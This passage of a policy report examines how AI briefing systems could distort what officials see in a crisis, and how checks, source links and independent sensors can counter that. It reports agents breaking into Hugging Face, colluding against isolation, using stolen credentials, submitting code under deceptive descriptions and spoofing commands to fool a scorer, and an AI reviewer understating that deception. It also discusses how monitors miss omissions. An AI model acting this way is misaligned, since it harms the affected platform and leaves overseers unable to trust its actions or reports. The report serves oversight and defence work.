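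The paper includes no experiment, so it doesn't show how often such attacks would succeed. The West Point cadets' results suggest that some trained responders would be harder targets than Dykstra's argument implies.

### When an AI caused the emergency

The hardest case is when an AI causes the emergency and investigators need AI to find out what happened. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, and about 5% were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI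 sells.

Two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, many of them millions of tokens (words or parts of words) long. If the average was two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, one person reading full-time would need around 65 years to finish.

The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that had taken part in the attack. Copies of it, often directing further copies, searched the transcripts for patterns and picked out a small number of passages for people to inspect. The copies produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and used about $400,000 in computing credits. METR says that without AI, an investigation like this would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available.

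The investigators checked this work by reading selected passages and trying to verify the AI's claims by hand. To find out whether the transcripts were complete, they took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity, though many transcripts had small gaps. They also compared their reconstructed times with 20 exact timestamps from OpenAI.

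The investigators used the message trace and the timestamps to check whether they had the right records. To check whether the AI had described those records fairly, they relied mainly on manual checks, which were difficult because short passages made little sense without their context. METR acknowledges that its staff had to defer substantially to the AI. The AI once left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and another time it invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators did not notice some of these mistakes for a while and expect that others remain.

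The AI also tended to side with the agents it was reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description, but the AI's write-up didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second AI agent to review the case, it suggested that the first AI might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the submission. METR found no specific evidence that either AI had understated the deception on purpose, but an unintentional understatement could mislead someone relying on the write-up just as much.

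The records were not fully reliable either, because more than 7% of the transcripts contained "spoofed" commands, where an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. All the examples METR found were small, obvious tests, and the agents' stated aim was to fool an automated scorer, not human investigators. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary with the same title that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. But this finding came from a sweep of the transcripts, which would have missed cases if it was done by an AI that was too charitable.

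METR says it cannot rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol lied or deliberately gave a misleading picture. Its staff noticed no lie but are not confident they would have noticed one. According to The Decoder, METR thinks investigators of such incidents should be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce its behaviour. METR could not do that with the internal model, which OpenAI had deactivated after the incident.

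The investigators arrived after the attack on Hugging Face was over, and OpenAI invited them back twice when the first data proved incomplete. A minister facing a similar attack on the power grid would need answers while the agents were still active and perhaps still altering the logs. Officials could use another company's model to read the logs, which would reduce the risk that the model is biased towards copies of itself. They could not realistically read all the logs themselves, so without AI they would have to make decisions with most of them unread.

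### Compared with deceiving human analysts

Spies and armies have long tried to mislead each other's analysts. AI intermediaries mainly change how many people an attacker can mislead at once, how quickly, and how much the attacker can rehearse.

Attackers can now automate much of the work. Hu and colleagues used one inexpensive model, GPT-4.1-mini, to write all their misleading posts, and those posts worked on models from four different families. Attacks can also take effect quickly. Apollo-9 appeared in chatbots' recommendations within hours, and Dykstra warns that people can circulate an AI summary before anyone notices what it omits.

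The greatest change may be that one flaw can affect many offices at once. An attacker who wanted to deceive 20 ministries used to have to convince analysts in each, who had different experience and doubts. If all 20 use the same model and search the same web, a page that misleads one may mislead the others at the same time, and when officials compare notes, their agreement will look like confirmation. An attacker can also buy access to the same commercial model and practise in private until the deception works, which is impossible with a ministry's own analysts.

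This advantage has limits. A ministry's system has its own instructions, filters and private documents, which the attacker usually can't see, and an update may undo months of the attacker's preparation. Defenders can also copy a model and test it thousands of times, which they could not have done with Philby. Once they find a flaw, the developer may be able to fix it for every office at once. But as Graves points out, a company that patches its model cannot recall the intelligence assessments the model has already influenced. If officials learned after six months that an attacker had been slanting their briefings, they would have to work out which decisions to reopen. In the blackout example, the minister would have cut the links long before anyone discovered the attack.

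## Would other sources of information expose the distortion?

A leader in a crisis has sources besides an AI briefing, and any of them could expose a distortion. In the blackout example, the briefing omits the maintenance note about the new control software. But the supplier's support line may already have taken calls from all six substations. The grid operator's chief executive can phone the engineer. A neighbouring country's grid operator can see the disturbance on its own instruments, and television crews are interviewing people in both towns. Inside the meeting, a minister whose department would suffer from a longer blackout has good reason to ask whether anyone has ruled out a technical fault. The AI controls none of these people, and some of them would gain from proving the briefing wrong.

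The best reason to doubt that an AI intermediary could steer a government is that other sources could expose the distortion. Suppose three sources each have a 5% chance of giving a wrong picture. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three will be wrong together in about 1 in 8,000 cases (0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05). The distortion would also have to last, and every new call or photograph could contradict it. Officials who catch the system slanting one page will probably stop trusting the others.

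### An imaginary adviser in a Taiwan crisis

An exercise at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, offers some support for this view. *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024) describes how technology and regional experts worked through a hypothetical Chinese blockade of Taiwan. They were offered a hypothetical AI assistant that could propose military actions and explain the likely consequences. The experts immediately asked how the system worked and why it made its recommendations, and they wanted to compare its advice with that of the others in the room. The AI became "just another voice in the process", and the experts needed reasons to trust it, as they would with any other voice.

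The assistant was imaginary, though, so it could not argue back. It also gave recommendations, which people expect to debate. People are less likely to question a list of events at the top of a briefing, and the experts might have debated what to do about the blockade without asking who had selected the facts.

Chivvis and Kavanagh also describe how the AI could dominate the meeting. One expert compared it to having Henry Kissinger, the formidable former secretary of state, at the table. If officials think a system knows everything, an analyst may hesitate to contradict it, especially when time is short. Rivalry between departments could also become a weaker safeguard, because the richest agencies will probably build the most advanced systems, and one department's AI could then have more influence than everyone else's.

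Newer exercises have used real models, but mostly in other roles. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) describes a simulated Taiwan Strait crisis in December 2023 in which a human-led security council and an AI one each responded to Chinese pressure. In the institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), an AI played Russia in a war game with NATO allies in the Arctic. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) covers sessions with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, in which criminals caused the crisis by exploiting a fictional AI model.

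These exercises test how AI behaves as a player or how officials handle an AI emergency. To test whether other sources would expose a distortion, organisers would have to slant an AI briefing and let officials telephone other people. The tools for this exist. *Snow Globe* (2025) describes a war-gaming platform that can give human players AI assistants. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* calls for giving AI the same role in war games that it has in real decision-making.

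### False alarms that other sensors contradicted

Nuclear warning systems provide better evidence, because the officers who run them have identified false alarms within minutes. On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, displayed a massive Soviet missile strike. Test software simulating an attack had reached the live display, and NORAD could not reproduce exactly how this happened, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

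In a memo included in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), Secretary of Defense Harold Brown explained to President Jimmy Carter how officers had caught a false warning of a missile attack. Some data went directly from the sensors to other command centres, where officers noticed anomalies in less than 60 seconds. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars that should have detected them were working normally and had found none. The satellites that detect launches had found nothing either. Officers concluded in less than six minutes that the attack was not real, but by then fighters had taken off, and so had the president's airborne command post, without Carter aboard.

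Direct sensor data mattered more than the number of screens showing the attack. Forden writes in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that NORAD's headquarters, the Pentagon's command centre and a backup centre in Maryland all displayed the false attack. An officer who telephoned the other two centres and asked only what their screens showed would have received two worthless confirmations. The officers instead reviewed the raw satellite data and checked with the radar stations.

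The warning may have nearly reached President Carter. Robert Gates, who later became secretary of defense, wrote that Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was told first of about 250 missiles and then of 2,200. Brzezinski knew that Carter would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. A minute before he planned to call Carter, he learned in a third call that other warning systems had reported no launches. The details are uncertain, because Gates heard the story from Brzezinski and puts the calls at three in the morning, while Forden puts the alarm shortly before nine.

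A false alarm about seven months later was easier to recognise. On 3 June 1980, a 46-cent computer chip apparently failed and put the digit 2 into messages that should have reported zero missiles. Displays jumped from two missiles to none and then to 200, and different command posts sometimes had different numbers. Bomber crews started their engines, but the raw sensor data again contained no sign of an attack. A deliberate deception would probably have kept the numbers consistent.

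On 26 September 1983, Soviet Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was monitoring a new satellite warning system when it reported five American missiles. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had triggered the alert. Petrov judged it a false alarm, mainly because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles. He also distrusted the new system, and ground radar had found nothing unusual, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*. The radar could not have detected missiles until minutes after launch, so the lack of a detection was at first only weak evidence of a false alarm.

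Petrov's judgement was sound, but it worked because the false attack was implausibly small. Forden thinks the Soviet Union might have launched its own missiles if the reflections had looked like hundreds of launches. A system that could predict its readers' expectations could invent an attack large enough to seem plausible.

The US military therefore requires confirmation from two different kinds of source before it launches a retaliatory strike, a rule known as "dual phenomenology". Infrared satellites detect the hot exhaust of a missile, and radar detects the missile itself in flight. RAND, a research organisation, points out that both can produce false alarms, but usually for different reasons. Sunlight on clouds can cause a false alarm from a satellite but not from radar. In 1995, by contrast, a Norwegian research rocket looked like an American missile to Russian radar technicians. Russia's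 satellites covered the American missile fields, so Forden infers that President Boris Yeltsin knew from them that no mass launch had taken place.

### When separate sources share a part

The once-in-8,000 figure holds only if the sources fail independently. In a common-cause failure, several apparently separate safeguards fail together because they share a component. Engineers have a standard formula for this. Let *p* be the chance that any one source fails, *n* the number of sources, and *β* the share of failures that come from a common cause and so affect every source at once. The probability that all of them fail is

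P = βp + ((1 − β)p)^n.

If three sources each fail 5% of the time and have nothing in common, the chance that all three fail together is 0.05³, or one in 8,000. If half of each source's failures come from a cause all three share, the chance is 0.025 + 0.025³, or about one in 40. The first term covers the shared cause, and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. Each source still fails 5% of the time, but all three are about 200 times as likely to be wrong together.

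| Share of failures in common (β) | Three sources all fail | Five sources all fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 3.2 million |
| 1% | 1 in 1,600 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 196 | 1 in 200 |
| 50% | 1 in 40 | 1 in 40 |

Adding two sources makes it 400 times less likely that every source fails at once if no failures are shared, but it hardly helps once a tenth of failures are shared. Using more reliable sources reduces the risk only in proportion to the drop in their failure rate. If half of failures are shared, halving each source's failure rate from 5% to 2.5% lowers the chance that all of them fail together from one in 40 to one in 80.

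A minister who checks a briefing against other sources might not notice that they share its origin. Suppose the minister doubts the briefing and phones the energy regulator, where the duty officer reads out a summary that the same model wrote from the same reports. An allied embassy agrees that the incident looks like an attack, because the minister's own department sent it a situation report an hour ago. A television reporter says so too, quoting a press release that the briefing system drafted. The minister has now heard the same account from four places without anyone lying. Robert McNamara had a similar problem in 1964, when he couldn't see how the intercepts that seemed to confirm the Tonkin attack had been selected.

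The formula also treats failures as accidents. An attacker, or a misaligned system that understood its position, would concentrate its effort on whatever the sources had in common.

### Would a second model help?

A ministry could check its model against another company's, but models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. In one set of multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong answers, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but accurate models made similar mistakes even when they came from different companies.

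The 60% figure measures how often two models agree when both are wrong, not how often they go wrong together, so it is not β. But it does mean that agreement between two models is weaker evidence than it seems.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean they rose and fell exactly together. Spiro concludes that the three acted like "a single oracle with noise". This probably overstates how much the models have in common. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors even if they had never shared any information, because both would make the same error each time. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes the broader point that estimates of excess agreement can change drastically with the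 baseline chosen for comparison.

Spiro also found some support for the objection. The human forecasters on Metaculus, the prediction website that supplied the questions, were much more accurate than any of the three models. Spiro looked at 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch and found no clear sign that the models' biases had spread to the human forecasts. The test could easily have missed a small effect, and Metaculus attracts unusually skilled forecasters. Still, a few people who form their own views may protect a minister better than a second model.

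Models can also differ in judgement. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a study of simulated nuclear crises, contrasted Claude's careful management of escalation with GPT's optimism and Gemini's scheming, and warned that results could depend on which system a government used. But the models in that study acted as leaders rather than filtering information for them. A second model might give a minister different advice about the blackout but still miss the maintenance note if both models read the same 40 selected reports.

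Combining data can introduce a shared source of error even when the individual sensors are good. *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Richter and Tom, 2026) describes Chinese research on using machine learning to merge readings from several sensors into one verdict about an incoming missile. The merged system can tolerate noise or the loss of a sensor, and it can respond faster. But an officer who sees only "missile attack, high confidence" may not be able to tell whether radar and satellite each detected the missile, or whether a strong false signal from one outweighed the lack of a signal from the other. Richter and Tom think China probably lacks a firm two-sensor rule, though they acknowledge that secrecy makes it hard to be sure.

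### False confidence in nuclear decisions

Most public debate about AI and nuclear weapons concerns who, or what, may order a launch. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep that decision. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, published by the Arms Control Association, Shanahan (2025) argues that a harder problem remains, because AI used earlier in the process could create "false confidence in the information" that leaders rely on, even if it has no role in ordering a launch.

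Shanahan, the former head of the Maven project, notes that many systems feed into a nuclear decision. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate systems for nuclear command, control and communications. Many more intelligence tools and conventional sensors lie outside that network but affect what it reports. An analyst might use a language model to outline a problem, and another office might build the result into an assessment for nuclear planners without mentioning the AI. An early error could then pass through several systems to a leader who might not know that AI had been involved, and people under pressure might trust the output too much.

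In terms of the formula, a president who receives three matching assessments may believe the chance of a shared mistake is one in 8,000 when it is one in 40. The president would be better off with one assessment and an accurate idea of how much to trust it.

Shanahan gives no example of this happening, and he says there is no evidence that any nuclear state intends to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. He also accepts that some effects may differ little from those of older technology. The 1979 alarm supports this point, since an ordinary computer put the same false attack on three sets of screens. It also supports his concern, because the officers needed sensor data that had not passed through that computer.

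### What a crisis changes

Time pressure reduces the number of useful sources, because one that responds after the minister has given the order cannot change it. If three independent sources each have a one in 20 chance of being wrong, the chance that all three are wrong is one in 8,000. If only two respond in time, the chance that both are wrong is one in 400. Fewer people also read the underlying reports when everyone is busy, and secrecy may exclude the person who would have recognised the problem.

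Officials may also relax their checks during a crisis. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, examines a 2011 US missile-warning manual that newer rules may have replaced. In peacetime, operators in the network that warns regional commanders had to take two actions to release a missile report, which made accidental reports less likely. In a crisis or war, a site commander could reduce this to one. Regional commanders had also accepted more false reports in return for faster warnings, because short-range missiles arrive quickly. The manual required unambiguous information for warnings to national leaders, but Hayes notes that the network carrying those warnings relied partly on the same satellites and ground stations as the regional one.

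International tension can make a false alarm more believable. The political scientist Scott Sagan, cited by the National Security Archive, argues that officers in 1979 and 1980 might have reacted more strongly if relations with Moscow had been worse. Petrov, however, doubted his alarm even though it came less than four weeks after the Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner and killed 269 people (WGBH, *Stanislav Petrov, the Man Who Saved the World, Dies at 77*, 2017).

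Decision-makers also scrutinize information more closely in a crisis. On an ordinary day a minister may accept a summary without checking it, but during a national blackout the same minister calls in experts, telephones the operator and asks what else could explain the failure. Senior officers immediately held a conference to assess the 1979 warning. After the June 1980 alarm, the command centres set up a continuous telephone conference so officers could ask each other what their sensors had detected.

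Which effect is stronger probably depends on how long the crisis lasts. A blockade lasting weeks gives allies, journalists and rival departments time to find a distortion, while a missile warning leaves only minutes. AI could slow decisions or speed them up. Chivvis and Kavanagh's experts expected to lose time questioning the assistant, but in a US Air Force war game, new AI tools made a command staff's decisions seven times faster, according to Breaking Defense. Staff are safer if they use the saved time to call people, but if they use it to decide earlier, fewer sources will have reported by then.

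### Hiding, delaying or inventing an event

How well other sources protect a leader also depends on the distortion's purpose. Hiding an event usually requires the most control, because a single believed witness can reveal it. A briefing system could not hide a blackout from two towns, but it might hide an intrusion that left traces only in computer logs. To do so, it would have to control almost every route from those logs to the minister for as long as the intrusion mattered. The operators at Natanz were vulnerable in this way because their displays and alarms all took readings from the same controllers. Hiding an event's cause is easier, because the whole country can know that the lights are out without knowing about the maintenance note.

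A system initially needs only one trusted channel to report an invented event, but every source that should have noticed the event can then contradict it. The false attack of 1979 was easy to disprove because more than 200 missiles should have appeared on radar. An invented cyberattack would be harder because television crews and neighbours would not expect to see anything. Officials could make a dozen phone calls without disproving a claim such as "There are signs of outside commands" if only an engineer with the local logs could refute it.

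An AI intermediary may need to control only a few channels for a few hours to delay information until after a decision, and the delay can work even if the full truth comes out later. Chivvis and Kavanagh considered a fake video in which Chinese security forces arrest Taiwan's president, and warned that proof of the fake might arrive too late to stop public demands for a tougher American response. In the blackout, it would be enough to delay the supplier's message about its faulty software until after the eight o'clock briefing.

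Requiring two sources to agree before officials respond makes it harder to trigger a response with a false report, but easier to delay a response to a real attack. Suppose each of two independent sensors has a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing is happening and a 5% chance of missing a real attack. If officials respond when either sensor reports an attack, they will respond to 9.75% of non-events and miss 0.25% of real attacks. If they wait for both, they will respond to only 0.25% of non-events but miss 9.75% of real attacks. An AI system would then have to corrupt both sensors to provoke a response, but could prevent a response by silencing either one.

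Scrutiny has a similar drawback. The Carnegie experts' habit of questioning the AI would protect a government from being rushed into a strike or a needless disconnection. But if an attacker were already moving through the grid, a briefing that raised just enough doubt to prompt an hour of phone calls could do as much damage as one that everybody believed.

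## How can responders keep a view of events that the AI does not control?

Checks take time away from the response, so a government has to decide before an emergency which ones to make and who will make them. No single check catches every distortion, and omissions are harder to catch than invented facts.

### Links from each sentence to its source

If every sentence on the minister's page linked to the report behind it, an aide could open the engineer's half page and see that nobody had checked the local logs. Links help readers catch invented facts, missing caveats and separate reports merged into one. They don't reveal omissions, because a missing fact has no sentence to link from, and they don't correct a misleading ordering of the facts. Opening all 12 sources would take 24 minutes at two minutes each.

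US intelligence agencies already have a binding rule of this kind in *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (ICD 206), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees them. Analysts must add a numbered endnote whenever they cite a source or a judgement depends on one, and should cite the most original source they can. They must also warn readers when the information in a source is much older than the source itself. A similar warning on the Minab record might have led someone to look for a newer photograph of the school.

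The rule is weakest in an emergency. If a crisis leaves no time for full sourcing, an agency may send out its assessment without sources and reissue it with them within 30 days, which may be too late for the minister, who has two hours. The rule also covers only the types of product that agencies have put on a central list, so an answer an ambassador gets directly from a chatbot probably falls outside it. And it forbids analysts to add optional citations merely to show how widely they searched. This keeps the endnotes short, but a reader can't tell from them whether the analyst rejected a report or never saw it.

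In the near miss with the Chinese ship, officials found the error when they went back to the underlying intelligence. This is good evidence that tracing a claim to its source works, but also that people often don't do it until late. Links to sources also have to lead to the right place, and in 2025 AI assistants frequently gave wrong ones.

### Labels that stay on the text

In the same episode, commanders could not see that the report's conclusion came from a chatbot. A label would have helped only if it had stayed attached when the analyst reformatted the text.

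US intelligence agencies also had a rule about this, a standard for citing open sources that ODNI issued in December 2024. It covers AI-generated reporting and generative AI systems and applies to all the agencies, according to Federal News Network. Babel Street, which sells intelligence software, reproduces a sample citation from the standard that names the AI platform and gives the whole prompt, a request for a formal report on Beijing with citations from National Geographic. An officer who had seen the prompt behind the ship report could have asked what the chatbot had read. The near miss came more than a year after ODNI issued the standard, and it isn't publicly known whether the standard covered the analyst's report or, if it did, whether the analyst ignored it.

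An amendment described in *Kelly Secures AI Oversight Provisions in Annual Intelligence Bill*, a release from Senator Mark Kelly's office, would require all AI outputs to carry a mark visible to every user, including military personnel, so that they validate the output further where appropriate. The proposal is part of the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), which the committee sent to the full Senate in May. In July, the House intelligence committee passed its own version, which would create a chief AI officer for the intelligence agencies, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026).

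A label takes a few seconds to read. It corrects the false impression that a person weighed the sources, but it doesn't show what the AI left out. It also becomes less useful as AI use spreads, because readers learn almost nothing from a mark that appears on 95 out of 100 reports. They would learn more from a line such as "AI selected 40 of 4,000 reports and drafted this page; an official has opened 12 of them." The West Point cadets' results suggest that people respond to such descriptions, so the line has to be accurate.

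Britain has advice on this question but, as far as the published advice shows, no binding rule. In *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, an Alan Turing Institute study for two British intelligence bodies, Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024) recommend standard wording for the limits of AI-based intelligence and a threshold for when an assessment should mention AI at all. They would keep the main text readable for non-specialists and give technical details on request. They also recommend training for analysts and decision-makers, formal accreditation of AI systems, and short, optional expert briefings just before meetings where a major decision rests on AI.

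The advice draws on interviews and focus groups with 30 people and an exercise in which 16 senior officials reacted to invented AI outputs about election security. The officials generally trusted AI more to identify events than to find their causes. That distinction would be useful in the blackout, because open breakers are easy to count but the minister's decision depends on why they opened. But Hughes and colleagues excluded tampering with AI systems from their study, so their advice is better suited to accidental errors than to attacks.

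### Raw reports and instruments

The officers who dismissed the false missile attack of 1979 had sensor data that had not passed through the faulty computer. A grid operator can similarly keep one display that takes readings directly from the breakers, and a ministry can keep an archive of all 4,000 reports that staff can search without the briefing system. Checking these sources exposes invented events and altered wording, but it fails if someone has falsified the readings themselves, as at Natanz. A minister will also need an engineer to interpret a breaker log.

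Even with access to the reports, responders need time to read them. An aide who spent thirty seconds on each of 100 reports, chosen at random from the 3,960 rejected, would need 50 minutes and have about a 2.5% chance of seeing the maintenance note. It would be better to use a fixed rule. For example, ordinary search software could list, in order of arrival, every report from the past day that names any of the six substations, leaving out automatic alarms. The maintenance note would appear on that list however low the AI had ranked it, unless its author had used a different name for the sites.

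People also need a reason to look, which the operators in Ohio lacked while their alarms were silent. A control room can set its alarm system to sound a short test at fixed intervals. If a test doesn't sound, the operators know the system has a fault.

The archive is useful only if the AI cannot change it. *Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security* (Pistillo, Faraone and Herman, 2026) gives an example of how to arrange this. An intelligence agency's AI has to summarise 11 pages of handwritten notes from a top-secret briefing for an analyst cleared only for secret material. Some lines have no security marking. The AI should leave those lines out, tell the analyst that they exist and send suggested markings to a person for review.

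The paper's method is to start from the wrong responses and work out which permissions they would require. Here, the AI would need permission to edit the notes or to write summaries from unmarked lines. The agency can remove both permissions without preventing the right response. It could also make the AI report what it excluded, which the law does not require.

This proposal has only one invented example and mostly addresses leaks of secrets, but its approach would still help in the blackout. If the briefing system can read the 4,000 reports but cannot edit or delete them, it cannot hide a rejected report from a later search. Ordinary software can also list the rejected reports by subtracting the 40 it selected from the 4,000, so nobody has to rely on the AI's account of what it excluded. The AI could still slant the page, because it must have permission to write it.

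### A second summary

A ministry can have another company's model, or a person, review the same reports. This can catch mistakes that only one system makes and hidden instructions that only one model follows. It helps much less when both reviewers have read the same planted material or tend to make the same mistakes. The second reviewer must read all 4,000 reports, not just the 40 that the first system chose.

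Comparing the two selections is faster than comparing two pages of prose. Suppose each model picks 40 reports and they have 25 in common. Software can list the 30 reports that only one model picked, and an aide can read those in 15 minutes. The list will include the note if exactly one model picked it. If neither did, the note will be missing from the list, and the overlap between the selections may make the minister more confident.

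A person working alone for two hours could read only 240 reports, or 6% of the total. But that person can call the engineer and ask what happened that afternoon, which a model confined to the archive cannot do. It would be better for them to write their account before seeing the AI's page, given how strongly a first summary influenced the shoppers.

### Someone to look for what is missing

Source links and labels only help responders check what is on the page. To find omissions, a government can assign a named official to ask what is missing. The official might ask what changed at the substations today, and which engineers would normally have reported by now but haven't. They might also ask what the reports would look like if the problem were a technical fault, and whether there is a third option besides cutting the links or keeping them.

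Such questions can expose omissions, slanted framing and narrowed choices, and they are among the few defences against false conclusions drawn from true statements. Twenty minutes and a few telephone calls might be enough, but the official will still miss anything that nobody in the room can imagine.

The official can use ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), known as ICD 203, as a checklist. It binds the same US agencies as the sourcing rule, and it requires analysts to distinguish information from judgement, explain their uncertainty, assess plausible alternative explanations and acknowledge significant evidence against their view. "There are signs of outside commands" would fall short. An acceptable page would report that one engineer suspects outside commands, that nobody has checked the logs, and that a technical fault could also explain the outage. Daily crisis reports and similar updates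 should also note any change in their judgements, which would make it harder to slip the supplier's message into the nine o'clock update unnoticed.

ICD 203 does not mention AI, but it applies to every analytic product, including those an AI helped to write. A page could meet most of its requirements and still steer the minister. For example, the directive prescribes terms for probabilities, and "roughly even chance" covers 45% to 55%. In the earlier calculation, the minister stands down if the chance of an attack is 49% and cuts the links if it is 51%, but the same phrase would describe both probabilities.

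To enforce the standards, agencies review samples of their products, and an ODNI ombuds hears analysts' complaints in confidence. Neither process is quick enough for an emergency. Analysts outside ODNI must normally try their own agency's procedures before going to the ombuds, unless they fear those procedures will expose them.

The official also needs to be able to speak up safely, because someone who expects to lose their job for asking about the supplier's software may not ask. Curlee (2026) argues in *What They Want to Hear* that American intelligence staff are learning to stay silent because of firings and revoked clearances.

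The evidence for appointing a challenger is indirect. Readers in disclosure experiments by Jin and colleagues were too trusting, which is a good reason to make suspicion somebody's duty. But those readers weren't dealing with AI briefings, and colleagues may soon stop listening to an official who questions every page.

### Drills without AI

In a drill, organisers can switch off the briefing system and have officials work out what is happening from telephone calls, logs and raw reports. Officials learn whether they could manage without the system, though the drill doesn't reveal whether the system distorts what they see. They may find that half the telephone numbers are out of date, or that nobody on the night shift can read a breaker log. Regular practice should also preserve their skills. Some doctors became worse at endoscopy after relying on AI, which is a reason to expect officials'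 skills to fade too, though the work is very different.

A four-hour drill for 20 people uses 80 hours of staff time, but none of it during an emergency. Organisers can get more from the same day by switching the AI back on and planting a slanted page. They can tell participants what they missed. Immediate feedback helped people resist bad AI advice in experiments by Jones and colleagues. The organisers also learn how often their checkers notice a distortion, which a government needs to know to work out how many briefings to check.

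### How many briefings to check

Suppose a share *p* of all briefings is faulty and an official checks *n* of them at random. The chance of finding at least one faulty briefing is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

For a 95% chance, *n* must be at least ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p). The table shows the results, assuming each check takes 20 minutes.

| Faulty briefings | Checks for a 95% chance | Staff time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 10 hours |
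| 1 in 100 | 299 | 100 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1,000 hours |
| 3 in 10,000 | 9,985 | 3,300 hours |

These numbers assume that the checker recognises every fault. If a drill showed that checkers notice only 30% of faulty briefings, finding a fault present in one briefing in 100 would take 998 checks instead of 299.

Random checks are a good way to measure common errors, such as those in the Home Office's asylum summaries, but a poor way to catch rare ones. If only 3 briefings in 10,000 are distorted, 299 checks have less than a 9% chance of finding any. An agency that found nothing in those checks could reasonably conclude that its system did not make frequent errors, but not that it was safe to rely on during a blackout.

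The agency can do better by checking the briefings with the highest stakes. Suppose it produces 10,000 briefings a year, and 50 of them inform decisions that are hard to reverse. If something is distorting briefings to influence such decisions, the three bad ones are probably among the 50. The agency can check all 50 in about 17 hours a year, and it can finish each check before the decision is made. Spending an hour on each would still take only 50 hours, and would leave time to search the rejected reports.

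The agency should keep checking some routine briefings, because the AI might use them to influence decision-makers gradually. It should choose which ones to check only after the AI has written them, so that the AI can't know in advance whether a particular briefing will be checked.

### Treating a model as an insider

Governments have long had to deal with trusted people who misuse their access. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), a memorandum from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, proposes that the US government deal with AI models in the same way. In official definitions, an insider has authorised access and does harm with it, "wittingly or unwittingly". A model on a classified network has that access and could do harm with it, and the definitions don't depend on whether it intended to. But most existing rules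 refer to "a person" or to "personnel", so they may not cover a model.

The memorandum recommends testing models under hostile conditions that resemble their actual jobs, monitoring them continuously, and adding controls that would limit the damage if a model got past both. It also recommends that the government define in advance which behaviour disqualifies a model and how officials would withdraw its access. No agency has to follow these proposals. Pistillo and colleagues accept that a model that behaves badly in artificial tests will not necessarily do the same in use.

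The approach works less well against omissions from a briefing than against leaks, theft and sabotage, which are the memorandum's main concerns. Security staff can often detect those from unusual activity, such as a person copying files they have no reason to open. A briefing system has good reason to open all 4,000 reports, and leaving one out produces no unusual activity. Automated monitoring of a model's outputs and reasoning can catch some misbehaviour, but it also has difficulty detecting an omission that looks like ordinary editing.

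For a briefing system, the most useful part is probably the advance plan for withdrawing access. If officials find a slanted briefing during an emergency, they need to know immediately who is allowed to switch the system off and what will replace it. A government that has held drills without AI will already know both.

### Keeping the records

Some distortions are discovered only after the crisis, and only if the evidence has been kept. Investigators of a bad briefing would need the prompt, the answer, the model version, the time each report arrived, and a list of what the system selected and rejected. Storing these records doesn't delay the response, but it doesn't help officials who have to make decisions during the crisis.

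The October 2026 letter from Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia to President Trump was partly about such records. They argued that the Presidential Records Act of 1978, which made a president's official records public property, covers what the president and his staff type into chatbots and what they get back. According to Wilkinson, they asked for a briefing by 11 November on how the White House retains this material and detects failures to retain it. The Act is binding law, but its application to chatbots is the lawmakers' argument, and the White House can refuse their request.

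Other federal bodies have looser guidance. Wilkinson reports that the National Archives expects agencies to keep AI interactions they rely on to make decisions or conduct official business, but each agency judges when a use meets that standard. Ramzanali and Mullins (2026) warn in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances* that agencies that don't record their AI interactions effectively shield their decisions from oversight. The German digital ministry's reply that its minister had used no chatbots in his official role suggests how decisions can escape oversight this way.

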